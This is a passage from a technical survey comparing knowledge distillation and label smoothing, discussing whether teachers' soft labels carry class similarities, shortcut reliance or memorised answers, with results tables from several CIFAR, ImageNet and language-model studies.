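Waterbirds, CelebA and QQP cannot be used to test whether the ranking of wrong classes affects reliance on a shortcut, because with two classes there is only one wrong class. MNLI has only two wrong classes to rank for each example. The rank-based methods above are known for improving ordinary accuracy on data with ten or more classes. Those gains may not carry over to reducing shortcut reliance, because a teacher that uses the background can pass that reliance on to the student through its ranking.

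The next table illustrates this with invented logits for four species. The bird itself adds 4 to the logit for gull, 2 to the logit for tern and nothing to those for warbler or wren. A biased teacher also adds 3 to the logits for the two species that usually appear against the background in the photograph.

| Target for a photograph of a gull | Gull | Tern | Warbler | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
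| Biased teacher, sea | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Biased teacher, forest | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Biased teacher, forest, wrong classes tied | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Debiased teacher, either background | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gull comes first in every row, so methods that protect only the top class would not change the biased targets. Masking would not change them either, because no wrong class outranks gull. But the biased teacher moves the woodland birds from last place to second when the background changes, so a student trained to reproduce its ranking has to learn the background. A ranking loss would reinforce this. Giving the wrong classes equal probabilities removes the background's effect on the ranking, although gull's probability still drops from 0.88 to 0.53 when the background changes.

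With a debiased teacher, the ranking of the class probabilities should help instead. The student can learn from the ranking that gulls resemble terns, which it cannot learn from the background alone when both species appear over the sea. The coloured-digit students of Bassi and colleagues may have benefited in the same way.

The papers on permuted, repaired and ranked targets do not include the test that would separate these cases. It needs a dataset with many classes, a known shortcut and some examples that conflict with the shortcut, such as the Waterbirds images labelled by species. One student would learn from the teacher's full output, and another from the same output with equal probabilities for all the wrong classes and the true class's probability unchanged. The comparison would then be repeated with a biased and a debiased teacher. If the value of the ranking depends on the teacher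 it comes from, equalizing the wrong classes should raise worst-group accuracy under the biased teacher and lower it under the debiased one. If equalizing them makes no difference under either teacher, their order does not affect reliance on the shortcut, and any effect of soft labels must come from the probability they give to the true class.

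## Whether distillation and label smoothing generalise for the same reason

If soft labels work only by lowering the probability of the true class, distillation is a form of label smoothing that takes more computation, and evidence about how one method affects reliance on shortcuts should largely hold for the other. The two methods need separate evidence if a teacher's outputs contain information that smoothed labels lack. Experiments on this question mostly measure ordinary accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

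### Poor teachers and hand-made targets

The argument that distillation and label smoothing generalise for the same reason starts from their losses, which have the same form. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, concluded that distillation is label smoothing with a learned smoothing distribution. They argued that soft targets help by regularising the student, and that this matters at least as much as what the targets convey about similarities between classes. If so, even a teacher that is bad at the task should be useful.

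"Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization" tested distillation from weak teachers on CIFAR-100. MobileNetV2, a small network with 68.38% accuracy, raised a ResNet-18 from 75.87% to 77.28% when used as its teacher. The paper also tested teachers whose training was stopped early. A ResNet-18 trained for one epoch, with 15.48% accuracy, raised MobileNetV2 from 68.38% to 70.65%, while the fully trained ResNet-18 raised it to 71.05%. With a ResNet-50 teacher stopped at 45.82%, MobileNetV2 reached 71.45%, slightly higher than the 71.04% it reached with the fully trained ResNet-50.

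These teachers were poor, but 15% accuracy on a hundred classes is 15 times chance, and such a network may already have learned that a maple looks more like an oak than like a bus. Yuan and colleagues' hand-made targets are a stricter test because they involve no teacher network. The true class gets a probability of 0.99, the other classes share the remaining 0.01 equally, and a temperature of about 20 softens the result. Because every image of a class has the same target, and the target gives all the wrong classes equal probability, the student can't learn anything from it about a particular image or about which classes are similar.

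| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Hand-made target | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.15 | 79.07 | 79.22 | 78.84 |

The hand-made target did about as well as a real teacher on all four networks, but ordinary label smoothing did so only on the two larger ones.

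The hand-made target is closely related to label smoothing. *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?* (2022) describes it as a sharper smoothing distribution that depends on the label. Without the temperature, it would be label smoothing with a smaller weight. With 100 classes and a weight of 0.1 on the hand-made part, the true class would get a target probability of 0.999, the same as with $\alpha = 0.001$. The temperature changes how strongly the loss responds to each error, but the soft part of the loss still has its minimum at a finite logit gap, $\log(0.99 \times 99/0.01) = 9.19$. For ordinary smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is 6.80. If the hand-made target matches a teacher, most of the teacher's benefit may come from the finite gap.

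### The weight on the soft target

The main objection is that these experiments kept the overall target close to the hard label. Yuan and colleagues gave the hand-made target a weight of only 0.1 on ImageNet. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025), which reused the CIFAR-100 settings, also gives 0.1. With that weight and a temperature of 1, the true class keeps a probability of at least 0.9 whatever the soft part contains. If a bad teacher gives a photograph of a gull 0.05 for gull and 0.40 for warbler, the combined target is still 0.905 for gull and 0.04 for warbler, so the teacher's mistake does little harm.

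Yuan and colleagues chose the weight and temperature for the poor teachers by grid search, which could reduce a bad teacher's influence until its outputs were harmless. Their results show that almost any soft target can help when its influence is small, which is a weaker claim than that the target's content hardly matters.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tests higher weights in language models. It trains a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using a weighted mix of the actual next token and a teacher's probabilities as the target. One teacher was weaker than the student, with only 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training. With a weight of 0.2 on this teacher, the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 1.3% higher than with ordinary training, but with a weight of 1 it was 4.5% lower. The student's perplexity,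 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1.2% at a weight of 0.2 and by 31.6% at a weight of 1. A poor teacher can thus be a useful regulariser at a low weight, but its errors harm the student when the student has to rely on it.

### What smoothing removes from a teacher

Müller and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that the two methods differ. In their experiments, smoothing improved calibration and sometimes accuracy. A ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 went from 72.1% to 72.7% accuracy with $\alpha = 0.1$, and its expected calibration error fell from 15.0 to 2.4 percentage points with $\alpha = 0.05$. An Inception-v4 on ImageNet had 80.9% accuracy with and without smoothing, but smoothing cut its calibration error from 7.1 to 3.5 points.

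A network can become better calibrated without using better features. Müller and colleagues got calibration errors of 2.1 and 2.2 points on the same two datasets by training on hard labels and then dividing the finished network's logits by a constant. The division changes neither the features nor the predicted classes.

The tight clusters that smoothing produces make the network a worse teacher. Müller and colleagues plotted the internal activations for images of two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. In the network trained on hard labels, some poodle images resembled a tench more than others did. Smoothing almost erased these differences.

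To measure the loss of information, they estimated how much the difference between the two logits reveals about which of 600 training images of airplanes and dogs the network has seen. The maximum possible value is $\log 600 = 6.4$. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. Late in training it stayed slightly above $\log 2 = 0.69$, the value for a network whose logits reveal only the class.

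A teacher trained with label smoothing gives its student little information beyond the labels themselves. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%.

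Müller and colleagues made a more careful comparison on CIFAR-10, testing distillation and label smoothing at similar softness. They measured softness by the average probability on wrong classes, scaled to equal $\alpha$ for smoothed labels. Students of a hard-label teacher always outperformed students trained with label smoothing. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than those trained directly with smoothing, and sometimes worse. Since softness was similar, the advantage of the hard-label teacher must come from how its targets vary between images and classes. This fits the permutation tests, in which students kept only part of the benefit when the probabilities were shuffled among the wrong classes.

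*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) compared the two methods on four text classification tasks and found that they moved the model's confidence in opposite directions in most settings. Smoothing always pulls confidence towards a fixed level, but a distilled student inherits its teacher's confidence, including any overconfidence.

The information that smoothing erases could include a shortcut. If a teacher's output for a gull depends on the background, smoothing should reduce this dependence in its outputs for the training images, along with the useful differences between those outputs. A smoothed teacher might then pass on less of its shortcut through its soft labels. But its student would learn from nearly identical targets for all images in a class, and would run the same risk of favouring a consistent background as with ordinary label smoothing. Müller and colleagues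 did not test either effect.

### The dispute over smoothed teachers

In 2021, Shen and colleagues disputed the claim that label smoothing makes a network a worse teacher. They agreed that smoothing erases information but pointed out that it also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for a student to separate. In their experiments, teachers trained with label smoothing produced better students.

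In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) attribute the disagreement to temperature. They trained ResNet-50 teachers with and without smoothing, then distilled them into students without using the true labels. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The bird task has 200 species.

| Student and data | Temperature | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher |
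|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| | 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
| | 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| | 2 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| | 3 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 1 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| | 2 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| | 3 | 80.8 | 78.2 |

At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teacher was at least as good in every case. Higher temperatures hurt its students, especially the small ones.

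Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that smoothing does not erase all the information about which classes are similar. For photographs of standard poodles, the smoothed teacher still gives miniature and toy poodles noticeably higher probabilities than unrelated classes. Raising the temperature brings these probabilities closer to that of the true class. The student's representations of the breeds then drift towards each other, which undoes the separation that smoothing had created. They measured this drift for ten ImageNet classes. When the temperature rose from 1 to 3, each class moved closer to its four most similar classes on the training images, relative to 20 dissimilar ones.

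Another possible cause is that the same temperature gives softer targets with a smoothed teacher than with a hard-label one. Suppose a smoothed ImageNet teacher reproduces its training targets exactly, with 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999. At $T = 2$ the true class drops to 0.09, because the higher temperature raises each of the 999 small probabilities relative to the large one. For a hard-label teacher that gives each wrong class $10^{-8}$, the true class would still have 0.91. Much of the training of the smoothed teacher's student therefore goes into matching hundreds of nearly equal logits, which should be hardest for a small network.

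Temperature explains only part of the disagreement. It can explain the result of the digit experiment, where Müller and colleagues matched logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But on CIFAR-10 they used smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1, where Chandrasegaran and colleagues found such teachers harmless. The number of classes may matter here. With 200 species or 1,000 kinds of object, many classes have similar classes that smoothing can usefully separate them from, while CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

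The results also suggest that distillation has a benefit beyond that of label smoothing. The ResNet-50 teacher trained with label smoothing had an accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet, and a student with the same architecture reached 77.0% by learning from it at a temperature of 1.

### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li's *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) offers an explanation of what a teacher adds. In their multi-view theory, a class has several features, each enough to recognise it. Most training images show all of them, but some show only one. Two networks with different random starting weights can learn different features of the same class.

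Suppose terns are recognisable by a black cap or by a forked tail. A network that happens to learn the cap first soon classifies most terns correctly. Its loss is then so low that it learns little about the tail, and it memorises the few training images in which the cap is hidden. Another network may learn the tail and neglect the cap. Averaging their predictions gives a teacher that uses both features.

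The small probabilities in this teacher's output can then teach a student a feature it would not otherwise learn. If a gull in one photograph has a slightly forked tail, the teacher might give "tern" a probability of 0.05. A student that recognises terns only by their caps cannot reproduce this probability, so it has to learn about tails. Label smoothing gives every gull the same probability of being a tern, so it does not push the student to learn about tails. Self-distillation can help in the same way as distillation, because the student combines the features it would have learned on its own with those of its teacher.

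The theory assumes that every feature of a class remains valid at test time, so learning more of them can only help. Shortcuts violate this assumption. A network trained on Waterbirds treats the background as another feature of the class, and a student can learn to use it from its teacher just as it learns to use a forked tail.

Whether distillation then reduces reliance on the shortcut depends on how many of the teachers learned the core feature. For example, each of ten networks might use only the bird or only the background, and give a probability of 0.98 to the class that feature indicates. If three use the bird, the average output of all ten for a new gull in a bamboo forest gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.31. This is much higher than the 0.02 from a network that uses only the background, but the averaged prediction is still wrong. At least six networks would have to use the bird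 to make it right.

When one feature is much easier to learn than the others, nearly every network will learn it, so different random weights are unlikely to produce such a majority. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less dependence on a single feature when the features are about equally easy to learn, but little protection from a dominant shortcut. Students taught by ten biased networks had low worst-group accuracy, which is consistent with this.

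Lanzillotta and colleagues found some indirect support for the idea that distillation transfers features. On image tasks, they compared which pairs of images each network represents as similar. Distilled students matched their teacher more closely than label-trained students did, especially when training data was scarce. Distilled students with different starting weights also resembled one another. But in language models, distillation often made the match with the teacher worse. The measure also doesn't show whether the student would have missed the shared features without distillation, or whether those features are core features.

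### Shrinking the training data

If distillation worked only by regularising, its advantage over label smoothing should not depend much on the amount of training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this by training a teacher on a full dataset and students with the same architecture on a fraction of it. The table shows accuracy with hard labels and the percentage-point change when using label smoothing or distillation instead, averaged over five runs.

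| Share of the teacher's data | CIFAR-100: hard labels | Smoothing | Distillation | CIFAR-10: hard labels | Smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 | 56.9 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 | 74.2 | −0.8 | +6.0 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 | 78.8 | −0.2 | +4.8 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 | 82.4 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

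Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, while label smoothing made almost no difference. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore reject the idea that distillation helps because it acts as label smoothing.

The comparison is uneven in the upper rows because the teacher had seen data that the student lacked. A teacher trained on ten times as many images can pass on what it learned from them, which a smoothed label can't do. These rows show that distillation transfers information, but not why it helps when teacher and student have the same data. The last row is a fairer test of Yuan and colleagues' claim, and there distillation's gain was still four to five times smoothing's.

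The smoothing baseline was Yuan and colleagues' hand-made target, again with a weight of 0.1, so stronger smoothing might have done somewhat better. On the full CIFAR-100 data, this target improved a ResNet-18 by 0.47 points (standard deviation 0.41), whereas Yuan and colleagues had reported 1.49 points for the same architecture. The best evidence that hand-made targets can replace a teacher therefore did not replicate well in a second laboratory.

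The gain also depended on how soft the teacher's output was. Training students on only the teacher's top class reduced the gain, especially with little data, and higher temperatures increased it. When Lanzillotta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each student on the full dataset, the distilled students kept their advantage, so distillation had changed the features.

One of their experiments supports the regularisation account. They made teachers for six small or medium-sized datasets by fitting a new last layer on pretrained networks. On a dataset of car models, the teacher was only 55.0% accurate. A student trained on the labels reached 70.2%, and one that learned from this weaker teacher reached 73.8%. On the largest dataset, of food photographs, a weak teacher instead lowered the student's accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%.

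Lanzillotta and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between variance and bias. A student with few examples is sensitive to which ones it gets, and soft labels reduce this variance. But the student also takes on the teacher's systematic errors, including its reliance on shortcuts, and these do not shrink as the student's own data grows. More transfer data from the same source would make the student copy a biased teacher more faithfully without removing the bias.

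### Hard and easy tokens

Lu and Liu looked for a difference between the two methods in individual predictions. They sorted about 500,000 tokens by how uncertain an ordinary language model was about each one. Distillation lowered perplexity by 0% to 1% on the easiest tokens and by about 4% to 12% on the hardest. This pattern held for all four teacher sizes, each at its best mixing weight.

They contrast this with a profile for label smoothing, which they derived from a formula without training a smoothed model. It assumes that the benefit of smoothing is proportional to

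$$\log V - H,$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The benefit is then largest on easy tokens, where the model is most confident. Lu and Liu conclude that distillation can't be a form of label smoothing, because the two profiles run in opposite directions.

The formula is a weak basis for this conclusion. It gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and the uniform distribution, so it measures how far smoothing could move the prediction, not whether the move would improve it. Smoothing can make predictions worse by the measure that Lu and Liu use for distillation. In a translation experiment that Müller and colleagues cite, it improved translation quality but raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Lu and Liu say elsewhere that a regulariser such as label smoothing would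 help all tokens equally, which contradicts the formula.

The measured profile for distillation may also have a simpler explanation, which is that easy tokens have little loss to remove. If a method cut the loss on every token by 1%, perplexity would fall by 0.5% where the loss was 0.5 and by about 8% where it was 8. Many kinds of improvement would therefore be expected to produce larger percentage gains in perplexity on difficult tokens.

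In a second, more informative analysis, Lu and Liu checked whether the correct token was among the teacher's ten most probable tokens and whether it was among the ordinary model's.

| Correct token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the student's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 68% | About 0% |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Ordinary model only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
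| Neither | 23% | About 10% better |

The student improved most on tokens that only the teacher predicted correctly and got worse on those that only the ordinary model predicted correctly. Some of this is a selection effect, because any retrained model would tend to do better on tokens the first one missed and worse on those it got right. Training a second ordinary model from different random weights would show the size of this effect. Still, label smoothing treats all these tokens alike, so it could not produce differences that depend on the teacher's predictions.

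### Adding hard labels back

In Lu and Liu's experiments, training on some mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true next token nearly always beat training on the teacher's probabilities alone. The true token limits the damage where the teacher is wrong, and the best weight on the teacher's probabilities was lower for weaker teachers.

Mixing hard labels with soft labels can help even if the hard labels contain no new information. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) sampled each hard label from the teacher's token probabilities. Averaged over many samples, the loss on these labels is the same as the loss on the full probabilities, apart from a constant. The mixture still consistently outperformed soft labels alone, even though students trained on it matched the teacher less closely during training.

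Wang and colleagues explain this by exposure bias. A language model learns from text that the teacher wrote but later has to continue its own text, where an early mistake can lead to others. The student's error therefore has two parts:

$$\text{error on its own text} = \text{error on the teacher's text} + \text{exposure bias}.$$

Adding hard labels raised the first part and lowered the second by more. Wang and colleagues distinguish "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, such as a plus sign in a calculation, from "gardens", where several words would do. In their theory, whether a position is a bridge depends on how much the later error grows when a different token replaces the teacher's choice. Hard labels are safer at bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on one token, while soft labels preserve the alternatives in gardens. Methods that adjust the mixture of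 hard and soft labels for each token outperformed other distillation methods on reasoning and coding tasks across seven pairs of models.

An image classifier doesn't build on its own earlier outputs, so exposure bias can't explain why mixing helps there. Cui, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Labels In!*, found a different reason in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. Students usually train on random crops of these images, with a stored soft label for each crop. For ImageNet the labels take up 28 gigabytes, far more than the images. Storing fewer labels saves space but makes the targets less reliable, because a crop of a cat may look like a rabbit. Let $\hat p_s$ be the teacher's average output over $s$ crops, $\bar p$ its average over all possible crops, $\Sigma$ the covariance of its outputs and $e_y$ the hard label. Then

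$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat p_s - e_y\|^2 = \|\bar p - e_y\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{s}.$$

The last term is the error from using too few crops. Cui and colleagues reduce its effect by training on soft labels, then on hard labels, then on soft labels again. With a hundredth of the usual label storage, this reached 42.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 9 points higher than the previous best method.

These gains in ordinary accuracy could come with greater reliance on the background when the background is a shortcut. A hard label is the same for every crop, so a crop that shows only the sea is still labelled "waterbird", which teaches the student to associate the sea with waterbirds. A teacher that relies on the bird would give such a crop an uncertain soft label. This is consistent with the higher worst-group accuracy of students trained on a debiased teacher's outputs without hard labels.

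### Memorised answers

Soft labels can also carry information unrelated to similarity between classes. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher on random points with random labels from three classes, so that it could only memorise them. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points got about half of the other 40% right, though it had never seen them. A student trained on the hard labels for the same 60% got about 30% right, no better than guessing.

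The effect was stronger in a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training one teacher after it had memorised its 3,830 training examples but before it had learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of these examples answered all the others correctly. On sums that the teacher had not seen either, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, where the targets were nearly hard labels, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and with enough data they could learn the rule that the teacher had not learned.

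With enough soft labels, the student can reconstruct the function that the teacher computes, including whatever the teacher has memorised. This can explain correct answers to random questions, which neither regularisation nor similarity between classes can explain. A high temperature makes the reconstruction easier, but it also makes the student less likely to learn a better function than the teacher's.

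This also affects how to measure reliance on shortcuts. If a student correctly classifies some of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set without having trained on them, the soft labels may have transferred answers that its teacher memorised. A fair test of the student needs photographs that neither network was trained on.

### Requirements and effects of each method

The table compares the methods on ordinary data. The row for distillation also covers self-distillation.

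| Method | Needs | Targets convey | Ordinary accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | A smoothing weight | The true class and a fixed amount of doubt | Unchanged or slightly higher | Usually better |
| Distillation | A teacher and transfer data | The teacher's class similarities, confidence, errors and memorised answers | Usually higher, most of all with little data | Follows the teacher's |
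| Confidence regularisation | A teacher and a model of the shortcut | The teacher's class order, with more doubt where the shortcut is enough | Unchanged on MNLI, lower for duplicates on QQP | Better on MNLI |
| Mixed hard and soft labels | A teacher, and true labels or samples from the teacher | The teacher's probabilities, pulled towards one class | Often higher than with soft labels alone | Not measured in these studies |
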